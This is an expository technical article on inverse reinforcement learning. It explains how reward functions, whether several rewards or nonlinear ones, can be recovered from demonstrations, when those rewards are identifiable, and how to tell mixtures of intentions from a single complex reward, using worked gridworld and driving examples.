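# Recovering several reward functions and nonlinear reward functions from demonstrations

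## What inverse reinforcement learning recovers, and where one linear reward fails

Inverse reinforcement learning is a set of methods for inferring the goals of an agent, which may be a person, an animal or a machine, from a record of its behaviour. These methods represent the goals as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation the agent can be in, or to each action it can take there. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, an engineer supplies the reward function, and a program searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible.

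Inverse reinforcement learning is useful because reward functions are hard to write by hand. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging onto a busy freeway. A designer might give +1 for matching the speed of the traffic, but then has to account for the gaps ahead and behind and tune the whole reward by trial and error. Recordings of human drivers already reflect how to balance these goals. A program could also copy the drivers' moves without inferring any goal, and *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) divides the study of learning from demonstrations into these two approaches, copying behavior and recovering the reward. A recovered reward carries over better to new conditions, because a slight change in the environment can make a copied policy useless while the reward still holds.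 According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), the largest published application is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

The classic methods assume that the agent has one reward function and that this function is a weighted sum of predefined features, but either assumption can be false.

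### A gridworld with two landmarks

A walker is on a three-by-three grid with landmark A in the top left corner and landmark B in the top right. At each step it moves one square up, down, left or right, or stays put. This is a Markov decision process, the standard formal model for sequential decisions. It consists of states (the nine squares), actions (the five moves), transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a) (the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s), a reward function r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Moves in this grid always succeed.

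A policy gives, for each state, the action to take or the probability of each action. Discounting multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, and the return is the sum of the discounted rewards over an episode.

Features are measurable properties from which a reward may be built. Let f_A be 1 when the walker is on A's square or one step from it, and 0 elsewhere, and define f_B the same way for B. The top middle square is near both landmarks. The two squares on the left edge above the bottom row are near A alone, their counterparts on the right are near B alone, and the other four are near neither. A linear reward is a weighted sum of features:

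r(s) = w_A f_A(s) + w_B f_B(s), or r = w·f for short.

If both weights are 1, the top middle square gives a reward of 2 per step. A walker who starts at the bottom middle, goes straight up to that square and stays there gets nothing for two steps and 2 per step after that. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 2 per step forever has a discounted value of 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20, and the two-step delay reduces this to 0.81 × 20 = 16.2. No other policy does better from that start.

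### Running the problem backwards

Now hide the reward. An observer knows the grid and the moves and has some demonstrations, each a recorded sequence of states and actions by the agent whose reward the observer wants (the demonstrator). Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began by characterising every reward function under which an observed policy is optimal. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, writes out the condition for rewards that depend only on the state:

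Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every state s and action a,

where π(s) is the policy's action in s and V(s′) is the expected return from s′ under that policy. In words, the chosen action must lead to next states worth at least as much, on average, as those that any other action leads to.

A reward of zero everywhere passes this test, as do the true reward and ten times the true reward. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and suggested choosing a reward that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from other policies. Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling the reward never changes which policy is best, and neither does potential shaping, which adds a function of the current state and subtracts that function's discounted expected value at the next state. But *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and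 Toyer, 2022) points out that many of the candidate rewards lead to different behaviour, perhaps only in states that the demonstrator never visited, and this can do damage.

The linear assumption reduces the unknowns from one per state to one per feature. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that, under this assumption, a learner can be guaranteed to perform close to the expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, even if it never recovers that reward. This is because if r = w·f, a policy's expected return is w·μ, where μ lists the expected discounted total of each feature. Any policy with the demonstrator's feature totals therefore earns the demonstrator's return, whatever the weights are.

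The guarantee does not hold for nonlinear rewards. Suppose one walker spends half its steps near landmark A alone and half near landmark B alone, while another spends half near both and half near neither. Ignoring discounting, their feature totals are identical, so they score the same under every linear reward. But if the goal is to be near both landmarks at once, only the second walker achieves it, for half its steps.

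### Allowing for mistakes

Real demonstrators take wrong turns. Under the strict condition above, one wrong turn rules out every reward that makes it a wrong turn, including the true one. Most later methods therefore assume a soft-optimal policy, which picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its soft long-run value. Write Q(s, a) for the soft value of taking action a in state s, and from here on V(s) for the soft value of being in s. Two equations, the soft Bellman equations, tie them together:

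Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a)

The probability of an action is then P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). In compact form, the first equation is Q = r + γTV. The ordinary Bellman equation, which defines the values of an optimal agent, uses a maximum over actions instead of the log-sum-exp in the second line. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) shows that the log-sum-exp exceeds the maximum by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. It also shows that the equations have a unique solution, and that repeated substitution from any starting guess converges to it, multiplying the error by at most γ each round.

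Suppose the walker is in the centre square with one move left, and the value of the square it lands on is that square's reward. With both weights at 1, Q is 1.8 for going up, 0.9 for left and for right, and 0 for going down or staying. The walker goes up with probability 0.47, left or right with probability 0.19 each, and down or nowhere with probability 0.08 each. Multiplying both weights by five raises the probability of going up to 0.98. The size of the reward therefore determines how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. Its choices are close to random when the options are worth about the same, and become nearly deterministic as the differences in value grow.

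Because the model gives every action a probability, it gives the whole data set one too. For demonstrations D, indexed by i, with steps indexed by t, the log-likelihood is

log P(D | r) = Σ_i Σ_t [ Q(s_it, a_it) − V(s_it) ].

The step up from the centre contributes 1.8 − 2.56 = −0.76, which is the logarithm of 0.47. Most later methods maximise some version of this sum, usually with a prior or penalty that favours simple rewards. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011) observe in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* that without this extra term, a reward with one free number per state is unlikely to have any meaningful structure at the maximum. Such a reward also could not be carried over to a new grid.

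For a linear reward, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to each weight is the demonstrator's discounted total of the corresponding feature minus the total that the current soft-optimal policy would produce. The two totals are equal at the best fit, which is the feature matching condition from the previous section. Gleave and Toyer note that the same likelihood can also be used with a nonlinear reward, with the derivative of the reward replacing the feature. Feature matching then no longer justifies the method, though they report that the method still appears to work well in practice.

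Some papers define the model by giving each whole path a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The two versions are equivalent in a deterministic world like this grid, but they differ when outcomes depend on chance. The path version then treats a lucky outcome as something the agent can obtain by accepting a penalty, so it describes an agent who seeks risk.

Economists who study sequences of choices interpret the randomness differently. They assume that people choose perfectly, but that private reasons, which the observer cannot see, shift the value of each option from moment to moment. Kang proves that, for a standard distribution of these shifts, the economists' model and the soft-optimal model produce the same choice probabilities, so no amount of recorded behaviour can distinguish them. A walker who stepped left by mistake looks the same as one who had a reason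 to step left that day. The soft-optimal model can fit much unexplained variation as noise, including variation that comes from a second goal.

### Scoring a recovered reward

Levine and colleagues score a recovered reward by its expected value difference, which is the true reward lost by acting on the recovered one. To calculate it, they find the policy that is best for the recovered reward, measure its expected return under the true reward, and subtract that from the return of the policy that is best for the true reward. Comparing the two rewards number by number is of little use, since rewards that look quite different can lead to the same behaviour. Counting the states in which two policies disagree is not much better, because, as Arora and Doshi remark, a single wrong action can be decisive if it falls at a crucial point of the task. Calculating the expected value difference requires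 the true reward, so it is used mostly in simulations, where the researchers wrote that reward themselves.

### Five cases that the classic assumption does not cover

Suppose the walker's true reward is +1 near both landmarks, −1 near A alone, and 0 everywhere else. Moving from the top right square to the top middle changes only f_A, and the reward rises by 1. Moving from the centre to the square on its left also changes only f_A, but the reward falls by 1. A linear reward must use the same weight, w_A, for both changes, so it cannot represent this reward.

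Demonstrations may not reveal this failure. If they all start at the bottom middle, the walker goes straight up and stays there, which is also the best policy under equal weights of 1, so the expected value difference from this start is zero. From the bottom left, every shortest route to the top middle takes three steps, and the linear reward favours the one along the left edge, past A. That route earns a true return of 5.58, while the route through the bottom middle and the centre earns 7.29, so the expected value difference is 1.71.

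Levine and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a larger scale. In one simulation, on a 32-by-32 grid scattered with coloured objects, the reward near one colour was positive if a second colour was also near and negative otherwise. With 16 or more demonstrations, their nonlinear method found rewards that performed as well as the true one, while the linear method's rewards performed worse. In a second simulation, a driver went as fast as possible but avoided exceeding twice the speed of traffic within two car-lengths of a police vehicle. With discrete features, the nonlinear method was only modestly better than the linear one on the highways that supplied the demonstrations but far better on new highways, similar to the result from the bottom-left start in the smaller test.

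They say they chose these tasks to be hard for linear methods, and that they would expect a linear method to do about as well if it had the right features. In the gridworld, adding one feature, the product of f_A and f_B, is enough, since r = −f_A + 2 f_A f_B gives the true reward on every square. Whether a reward is nonlinear therefore depends on the list of features. But it is hard to know which features to add. With two colours, the discrete version of the object grid has 128 features, and so 8,128 pairs whose product could be added. A nonlinear reward instead replaces the weighted sum with a flexible function of the given features, whose shape the method has to learn.

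**Drivers with different aims in one data set.** In a pooled data set, half the drivers choose the fast option nine times in ten, and the other half choose the slow option nine times in ten. The choices split evenly overall, so the best single weight on speed is zero. This weight describes a driver who does not care about speed, although all the drivers in the data do.

Each driver's consistency is evidence against that fit. For a demonstration of ten separate choices, nine fast and then one slow, the single reward gives a probability of 0.5^10, or about 0.001. A model with two rewards, each of which underlies half of the demonstrations, gives about 0.019, some twenty times as much. With only one choice per driver, the two models would fit equally well. The single reward can be replaced by a set of hidden reward functions, called intentions, one of which applies to each demonstration. The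 number of intentions may also be unknown. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) lists several methods that cluster demonstrations in this way and mentions an application that sorted students into subtypes by their learning behaviour.

A single reward that depends only on position cannot capture a goal that changes during a demonstration. A thirsty mouse runs along a corridor to water, drinks, and then runs home the same way. The reward gives each spot in the corridor one set of action probabilities, so the fitted model treats the two purposeful runs as random choices of direction. Sorting whole demonstrations into groups does not help, because every demonstration contains both runs. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies cooperation in economic games, reports that researchers first modelled an animal's reward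 as a weighted sum whose weights drift smoothly over time, and more recently as a Markov chain that alternates between discrete intentions. People also change goals partway through. Arora and Doshi observe that driving in the rightmost lane differs before, during and after a merge. The single reward can be replaced by a sequence of intentions within each demonstration, with some probability of a switch at each step.

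**Speed against safety.** A driver who trades speed for safety at a fixed rate fits the classic assumption of one linear reward, and Abbeel and Ng had such tasks in mind. The assumption fails when drivers trade at different rates, or when the trade-off has no fixed rate. Suppose three routes have speed and safety scores of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). A driver who refuses any score below 3 takes the third route. No weighted sum with positive weights explains that choice, because the third route totals 4 times the sum of the weights, while the better of the other two totals at least 5 times that sum. Speed and safety here are objectives, which are known and matter to the driver at the same time, whereas intentions are hidden and only one is active at a time. The replacement method keeps a separate return for each objective and recovers the rule for trading one against another from the driver's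 choices.

A gambler who maximises the expected total always accepts an even chance of winning 10 or losing 8, because money already won adds the same amount to every option. A gambler who values the square root of the money in hand chooses differently depending on that amount. With 10 in hand, the bet is worth 2.94 on average and refusing is worth 3.16, so the gambler refuses. With 100 in hand, the bet is worth 10.04 and refusing is worth 10, so the gambler accepts. If the recorded state contains only the table and the bet, which are the same in both cases, no reward on states and actions produces both choices. The alternatives are a nonlinear utility applied to the total return, or a reward defined on an enlarged state that includes the relevant history.

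### The order of work

These cases can be mistaken for one another. If the data included the mouse's thirst, a single reward over position and thirst would explain both runs without any change of intention. Pooled demonstrations from consistent drivers with opposite aims can look like those of one careless driver. An analyst who picks a structure first and works hard to fit it will usually get a decent fit, whether or not the structure is right.

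The first step is to work out which differences between rewards unlimited demonstrations could reveal, since no algorithm can recover a difference that doesn't affect the demonstrator's behaviour. The next is to choose between several rewards and one more complex reward. Fitting makes sense only after these two steps, and the method depends on whether the problem involves a nonlinear reward, a known or unknown number of intentions across demonstrations, changes of intention within a demonstration, a trade-off between objectives, or a dependence on history. The last step is to test the recovered rewards and decide how far to act on them.

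## Checking how far behaviour determines a reward

Suppose an observer has watched a soft-optimal demonstrator long enough to know the exact probability of every action in every state, and also knows the transition probabilities and the discount factor. Many rewards can still fit the behaviour equally well. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) characterises exactly which ones do. A reward is identifiable if all the rewards that fit differ only in harmless ways, such as by the same constant added to the reward in every state and action.

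### All the rewards behind one policy

Under the soft-optimal model, log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Replacing Q(s, a) with r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)],

where E[V(s′)] is the average soft value of the next state after action a in state s. The observer knows log π but not V, and it turns out that the policy does not restrict V at all. Take any function v that assigns a number to each state, and put it in the place of V:

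r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

For this reward, r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] equals log π(a | s) + v(s). Taking exponentials and summing over all actions gives exp v(s), because the probabilities sum to 1. So v satisfies the soft Bellman equations for this reward. Those equations have only one solution, so v is the soft value function, and the soft-optimal policy is exp(log π(a | s) + v(s) − v(s)) = π(a | s). This only requires π to give every action a positive probability, so that the logarithm exists.

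Two rewards with the same soft-optimal policy therefore differ by w(s) − γE[w(s′)], where w is the difference between their value functions. This is potential shaping, and it is the only ambiguity for a soft-optimal demonstrator in one known environment. Counting unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so n numbers remain free, one per state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions.

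The count takes the amount of randomness in the choices as given. Doubling both the reward and the randomness leaves the policy unchanged, so *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) fixes the randomness at 1 and measures rewards in the resulting units. Rewards that depend on where the agent lands add another ambiguity. If an action leads to A or B with equal chance, a reward of 2 for landing at A and 0 for landing at B has the same average as a reward of 1 for each. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that an analysis of rewards on states and actions alone misses this ambiguity.

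### Same behaviour, different predictions

In a simple example, the environment has two states and two actions, "stay" and "switch". The discount factor is 0.5, and the agent stays 80 percent of the time in both states. Setting v to zero in both states gives a reward equal to the logarithm of the policy, called the plain reward here. Setting v to 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2 gives a shaped reward.

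| State and action | Next state | Plain reward | Shaped reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State 1, stay | 1 | −0.22 | 0.28 |
| State 1, switch | 2 | −1.61 | −0.61 |
| State 2, stay | 2 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| State 2, switch | 1 | −1.61 | −2.11 |

For example, the shaped reward for staying in state 1 is −0.22 + 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.28. With the rewards in either column, the agent stays exactly 80 percent of the time.

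Suppose the environment changes so that every action leads to state 1 (the "funnel" environment). The agent's actions no longer affect the future, so only the immediate rewards matter. Under the plain reward, staying is better than switching by 1.39 in both states, and the agent still stays 80 percent of the time. Under the shaped reward, the advantage of staying is 0.89 in state 1 and 1.89 in state 2, so the agent stays about 71 percent of the time in state 1 and 87 percent in state 2.

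In the original environment, an agent that left state 1 lost a discounted value of 0.5, and the shaped reward offset this loss with an extra 0.5 for switching. In the funnel, an agent that switches loses nothing, but the shaped reward still includes the extra 0.5.

This is consistent with a result that Cao and colleagues discuss, in which Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the best policies in every environment. The shaping term in the 1999 result depends on the state the agent reaches, so it adjusts when the transitions change. The table stores one number per state and action, and those numbers were right only for the old transitions.

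In the original environment, the ambiguity does not affect how policies compare. Starting from state 1, an agent that always stays earns a total of −0.45 under the plain reward and 0.55 under the shaped one. An agent that always switches earns −3.22 and −2.22. Shaping adds 1 to both totals, so staying is better by 2.77 under either reward. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that shaping leaves the difference between any two policies unchanged, as long as the transitions and the discount factor stay the same. The plain reward is therefore enough to compare policies, or to predict what the agent would do if one of its options disappeared. The expected value difference measured in the original environment is therefore also zero for every reward in the family, so a perfect score there is no evidence that the reward will carry over to another environment.

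### Separating the present from the future

The policy depends on both the immediate reward of an action and the value of the states it leads to. To separate the two, the observer needs to see the same agent in a situation where they combine differently.

The funnel is such a situation. In the original environment, the log-odds of staying in state 1 (the logarithm of the probability of staying divided by that of switching) equal the gap in immediate reward plus 0.5 × (v(1) − v(2)). In the funnel, they equal only the gap in immediate reward. If the agent stays 80 percent of the time in the original environment and 71 percent in the funnel, the log-odds are 1.39 and 0.89. They differ by 0.5, so v(1) − v(2) = 1. The observer can then rule out the plain reward and recover the shaped one up to a constant.

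State 2 provides a check, because the log-odds there must be higher in the funnel by the same 0.5. No single reward would fit an agent that stayed 71 percent of the time in both states of the funnel. The method assumes that the reward is the same in both environments, which is doubtful if the demonstrations come from people with different aims. A failed check is one of the few warnings the observer will get that this assumption may be wrong.

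Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments, or two different discount factors, generally identify the reward up to a constant. Their condition is awkward to verify. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a calculation. Write T_a for the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, with one row per current state, and use 1 and 2 to mark the environments. Since both policies come from the same reward,

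log π¹_a + (I − γ₁T¹_a) v¹ = log π²_a + (I − γ₂T²_a) v² for every action a.

These are linear equations in the 2n unknown values v¹ and v². The test puts the blocks I − γ₁T¹_a and I − γ₂T²_a side by side, stacks the rows for all actions, and computes the rank of the resulting matrix, which is the number of independent equations. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1. The rank can never reach 2n, because adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour. The original environment and the funnel give a four-by-four matrix of rank 3, so this pair passes the test. A researcher who knows the transitions can run the test before collecting any demonstrations.

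Rolland and colleagues tested a hundred randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and found the required rank of 35 every time. A 100-square gridworld also passed the rank test when the two environments differed only in how often the agent's moves didn't go as intended.

**Discount factors.** The test is simpler if two agents share an environment and a reward but discount the future differently. The observer subtracts the transition matrix of one reference action from that of each other action and stacks the results. The stacked matrix must have rank n − 1, and the two-state environment meets this condition. The reason is clearest for an agent that ignores the future entirely. It would respond only to immediate rewards, so under the shaped reward it would stay 71 and 87 percent of the time even in the original environment.

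A known deadline has the same effect, because nothing comes after the last step. Cao and colleagues show that an observer can identify a reward that stays constant over time from behaviour in finite episodes, if the observer knows the final payoff and the actions are varied enough. By their criterion, four steps are enough in the three-by-three gridworld when the walker starts at the bottom middle. But the observer has to estimate a separate policy for each time step, which takes many episodes.

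Two environments can pass the rank test and still be too similar to distinguish the rewards in practice. Suppose the only change in the second environment is that switching fails once in a hundred tries. The rank is still 3, but in state 1 the agent chooses to stay 80 percent of the time under the plain reward and 79.94 percent under the shaped reward. The observer would need about two million choices in that state for the gap to reach two standard errors, compared with roughly a hundred in the funnel. Estimating the transitions makes this worse, because small errors can raise the rank of a matrix that would fail the test if the transitions were known exactly. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a stricter test. The second smallest singular value of the matrix (a measure of how close it is to losing another dimension) must exceed ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor, where ε bounds the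 error in each transition matrix and k is the number of actions.

### Variables that the agent cannot influence

Adding more environments does not help if part of the state evolves on its own, such as the weather or the stock market. Suppose the walker's reward drops by 5 whenever it rains. The walker loses the same amount whatever it does, so it would behave the same way if the penalty were 50 or zero, even in environments with different rain patterns. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identifiable in such cases, even up to a constant.

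This matters less if the aim is to predict behaviour. An error in the penalty for rain does not affect predictions while the agent has no way to escape the rain. Rolland and colleagues therefore define a weaker goal, that every reward that fits the observed environments should also produce the best policy in a particular new one. They show that this holds exactly when observing an expert in the new environment would not rule out any more rewards, which can again be checked by comparing ranks.

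They tried this in a gridworld where a randomly changing wind pushes the agent around. The reward was never identifiable. Once they had experts from four environments with different winds, more experts added nothing, but the recovered reward still gave the best policy under new wind patterns. They also tested a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity drifts by itself. With 400 states, identification requires a rank of 799, and two environments gave only 552. The recovered reward still predicted the firm's behaviour in a third environment with much more volatile productivity.

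### Linear and nonlinear reward classes

So far the reward could be any function of state and action. The classic assumption that the reward is linear leaves fewer candidates and can remove the ambiguity even with a single demonstrator.

Suppose the observer assumes that the reward in the two-state environment is a constant plus a weighted sum of two features: "stay", which is 1 when the agent stays, and "state1", which is 1 when the agent is in state 1. The difference between the shaped and plain rewards in the table is

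−0.5 + 0.5 × stay + 1.5 × state1 − 1 × (stay × state1).

No weighted sum of the two features can reproduce the product at the end, so only one linear reward fits, up to a constant. It is the plain reward, with a weight of 1.39 on staying and 0 on state 1. Adding the product as a third feature, the same step that repaired the linear reward in the gridworld, lets the class represent every reward on the four combinations of state and action. These include all the shaped rewards, so the reward is ambiguous again.

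Any class flexible enough to represent every reward on states and actions, such as a sufficiently large neural network, has this problem. If the fitting method still returns a single reward, a prior, a penalty or the starting point of the search has selected it. Restricting the class to linear rewards makes that selection before fitting begins. If the agent's true reward is the shaped one, the linear fit is perfect in the original environment but wrong in the funnel.

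Knowing the right features can make a reward identifiable, though. In the investment model, the true reward is a weighted sum of the firm's output, its remaining capital and its investment. Rolland and colleagues have a version of the rank test for d known features, which adds d columns to the matrix. The required rank is 2n + d − 1 if the features can reproduce a constant reward and 2n + d if they cannot, and in the latter case even the constant is identifiable. The investment model reached the required rank of 803, and the method recovered the weights 1, 1 and −1. Output is a nonlinear function of capital, but the researchers already knew its shape. This test does not cover the larger class of rewards in which the shape must also be learned.

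A class of nonlinear rewards can still exclude shaping terms if its rewards depend only on the state. Levine and colleagues' nonlinear method, for instance, learns a reward from state features alone, without using the action. A shaping term w(s) − γE[w(s′)] fits into such a class only if E[w(s′)] is the same for every action. In the three-by-three gridworld, the walker can either stay put or move to a neighbouring square, so w must be equal on neighbouring squares, and therefore on all of them. The shaping term is then a constant, and the reward is identifiable up to that constant however nonlinear it is.

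This depends on the walker being able to stay where it is. If it had to move at every step, it would alternate between the dark and light squares of a checkerboard. With γ = 0.9, adding 1 to the reward on every dark square and subtracting 0.9 on every light one would then leave its behaviour unchanged. Cao and colleagues give the general condition, and Rolland and colleagues note that it is the same as their condition for two discount factors.

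The state-only assumption can also be false, and sometimes the data show this. No state-only reward explains an agent that stays put 80 percent of the time in each of the two states, because the agent would have to prefer state 1 when in state 1 and state 2 when in state 2. A penalty for the effort of moving, which depends on the action, would explain it.

**Finding undetermined weights.** Given a list of features, an observer can check for weights that the data cannot determine. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that two sets of weights produce the same behaviour exactly when the fitting objective is flat along the line between them, meaning that its matrix of second derivatives is zero in that direction. The flat directions are the same at every set of weights, so the observer needs to check only one set. A direction is flat when no choice of action ever changes the expected future total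 of that combination of features. If there are no flat directions, the squared error of the estimated weights shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations.

The environment determines which directions are flat. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example of two gridworlds with the same features but different layouts. Behaviour in one gridworld is consistent with strictly more rewards than behaviour in the other. A reward learned only in the less informative gridworld can fail in the other, while a reward learned in the more informative one works in both.

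### Choosing one reward by assumption

Often there is only one environment and no trustworthy list of features. The observer can then select one reward from the family by adding a normalisation. Economists commonly do this by assuming that one reference action has a known reward, usually zero. Kang traces the identification result behind this to Magnac and Thesmar (2002). If "switch" has zero reward in both states, the formula gives 1.39 as the only possible reward for "stay".

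*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) and van der Laan and colleagues use a broader version, which fixes the average reward in each state under some reference policy. The reference policy can always take the same action, or it can choose all actions with equal probability, in which case the rewards in each state might have to add up to zero. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that exactly one reward satisfies each such constraint and give a formula for it.

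Any normalisation works for comparing policies in the original environment, but it has to be true of the real reward for predictions in a new environment. Assuming a reward of zero may be reasonable for an option such as "buy nothing". But if the shaped reward is the real one, "switch" has a reward of −0.61 in state 1 and −2.11 in state 2, so assuming zero for it leads to the wrong prediction in the funnel. Van der Laan and colleagues suggest that researchers could instead set the average reward from auxiliary data in which they observed some rewards.

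**Few changes or few features.** Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that may change at every time step. Without the constant reward that made deadlines informative, each step has its own shaping ambiguity. They consider two assumptions that could replace constancy, either that the reward changes only a few times or that it depends on only a few features.

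One assumption is that the reward changes as rarely as possible. Their algorithm starts at the end of the episode and works backwards, extending an interval for as long as one fixed reward can explain the behaviour in it, then starts a new one. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes in polynomial time. The other assumption is that the rewards at all time steps are weighted sums of a few features, which the observer does not know beforehand. A matrix with these rewards as its columns therefore has low rank. Minimising rank directly is hard, so they minimise the sum of the singular values instead.

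The first method needs a very large amount of data. On a five-by-five grid with 50 time steps and five changes, it found all the changes from 8 million demonstrations, but only 1.1 on average from 200,000. This is partly because the formula uses the logarithm of each action's probability, and a small error in a small probability becomes a large error in its logarithm. The algorithm never reported more changes than there were.

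The low-rank method did well in a simulated test of transfer. It recovered a reward from the exact policy on an open grid, and this reward was then tested on a grid with added walls. The resulting policy gave the true agent's behaviour an average log-likelihood of −1.252, compared with −1.250 for the true reward and −1.324 and −1.355 for two earlier methods. The low-rank assumption was true in this simulation, so the result is not evidence of how often real rewards have this structure.

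### Demonstrators who never make mistakes

A perfect demonstrator reveals less about the reward than a soft-optimal one. If a soft-optimal agent stays 80 percent of the time, we can infer how much better staying is, whereas if an agent that always picks the best action stays, we can infer only that staying is at least as good.

Suppose the agent always stays in its current state. Let a and c be the rewards for staying in states 1 and 2, and b and d the rewards for switching out of them. With γ = 0.5, staying forever is worth 2a in state 1 and 2c in state 2, so staying is optimal if 2a ≥ b + c and 2c ≥ d + a. A soft-optimal agent's observed policy would give two equations for the four unknowns, but here we have only two inequalities. The rewards that satisfy them fill a four-dimensional region and can differ by much more than shaping.

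Some recent work computes the feasible set, which contains all rewards consistent with the observed behaviour, instead of choosing one reward from it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes this set with linear constraints and extends it to several imperfect demonstrators. For each demonstrator, the analyst specifies a bound ε on how far the demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible. This gives one feasible set per demonstrator, and the true reward must lie where all of them overlap.

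Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the overlap, and Kim and colleagues prove that it shrinks the overlap if the new demonstrator spends enough time on state-action pairs the others did not cover and has a tight enough bound. They scale rewards to be nonnegative and to sum to 1 over all state-action pairs. If earlier demonstrators covered 10 pairs and the new one spends 20 percent of its discounted time on other pairs, a bound below 0.2 / 10 = 0.02 is tight enough. With enough variety among demonstrators, the overlap can approach the set of rewards that make the best policy optimal, even if no demonstrator was close to optimal. They also construct data sets on which likelihood-based and ranking-based methods keep a fixed error while the error of the overlap becomes arbitrarily small.

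All of this requires the declared bounds to be correct, and a wrong bound can exclude the true reward without warning. Suppose one demonstrator always stays, another always switches, and the analyst declares both optimal. Their feasible sets still overlap, because a constant reward makes every policy optimal. The overlap contains only rewards under which staying and switching are worth exactly the same. If the two demonstrators had different goals, this is the same mistake as inferring zero weight on speed from the pooled drivers.

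## Deciding between several rewards and one more complex reward

A single reward that gives no weight to speed matches the overall choices of the pooled drivers, although none of them has that reward. For soft-optimal demonstrators, some single reward always reproduces the pooled action frequencies exactly, however many intentions lie behind the data.

### Pooled frequencies

Write π_k for the soft-optimal policy of intention k, and let c_k(s) be the share of all visits to state s that come from demonstrators with that intention. The pooled frequency of action a in state s is

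π̄(a | s) = Σ_k c_k(s) π_k(a | s).

Each intention's policy π_k gives every action a positive probability, so the pooled policy π̄ does too. Cao and colleagues proved that any such policy is soft-optimal for some reward, for example log π̄(a | s). If two equally common intentions choose "left" in some state with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the pooled demonstrations go left 50 percent of the time, and a reward that makes the demonstrator indifferent in that state fits them perfectly. Feature totals don't distinguish the two explanations either, because the pooled policy collects the same discounted total of every feature as the mixed group if the pooling weights each visit by its discount.

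The single reward can be nonlinear even when every intention is linear. Suppose drivers choose between two routes, and the left one has x more units of motorway. Three in ten drivers have a weight of 6 on motorway, and the rest have −1. Across all drivers, the share going left is 55 percent at x = 0.5, 49 percent at x = 1 and 38 percent at x = 2. A nonlinear method would infer that drivers like a little motorway and dislike a lot of it, though no driver has that preference.

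This reward also differs from the group's average reward, which rises steadily with x because the average weight is 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 1 = 1.1. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), which studies language models trained on people's choices between answers, proves that nobody can learn the average reward of a mixed population from anonymous preferences.

A better fit from a nonlinear reward is therefore weak evidence that any demonstrator has one. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) stresses that learning several reward functions differs from learning a nonlinear one. Both affect how often each action occurs in each state, but having several reward functions also affects which choices occur together.

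### Two choices by the same demonstrator

If the reward depends only on the current state and action, and a soft-optimal demonstrator visits a state twice with the same intention, its second choice there does not depend on its first.

| Choices | Two intentions | One indifferent reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left, left | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Left, right | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Right, left | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Right, right | 0.41 | 0.25 |

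The 0.41 is 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1². Both models predict "left" half the time on each visit, so only the correlation between visits is evidence for two intentions.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a general version for people who compare pairs of options. If the two answers are coded as +1 and −1, the covariance between two answers from the same person equals the variance, across people, of each person's average answer. In the example the averages are 0.8 and −0.8, so the covariance is 0.64, while a single indifferent reward gives zero. Disagreement rates give the same information. Two different people disagree 50 percent of the time, and one person disagrees with their own earlier answer 18 percent of the time. The gap of 0.32 is half the covariance.

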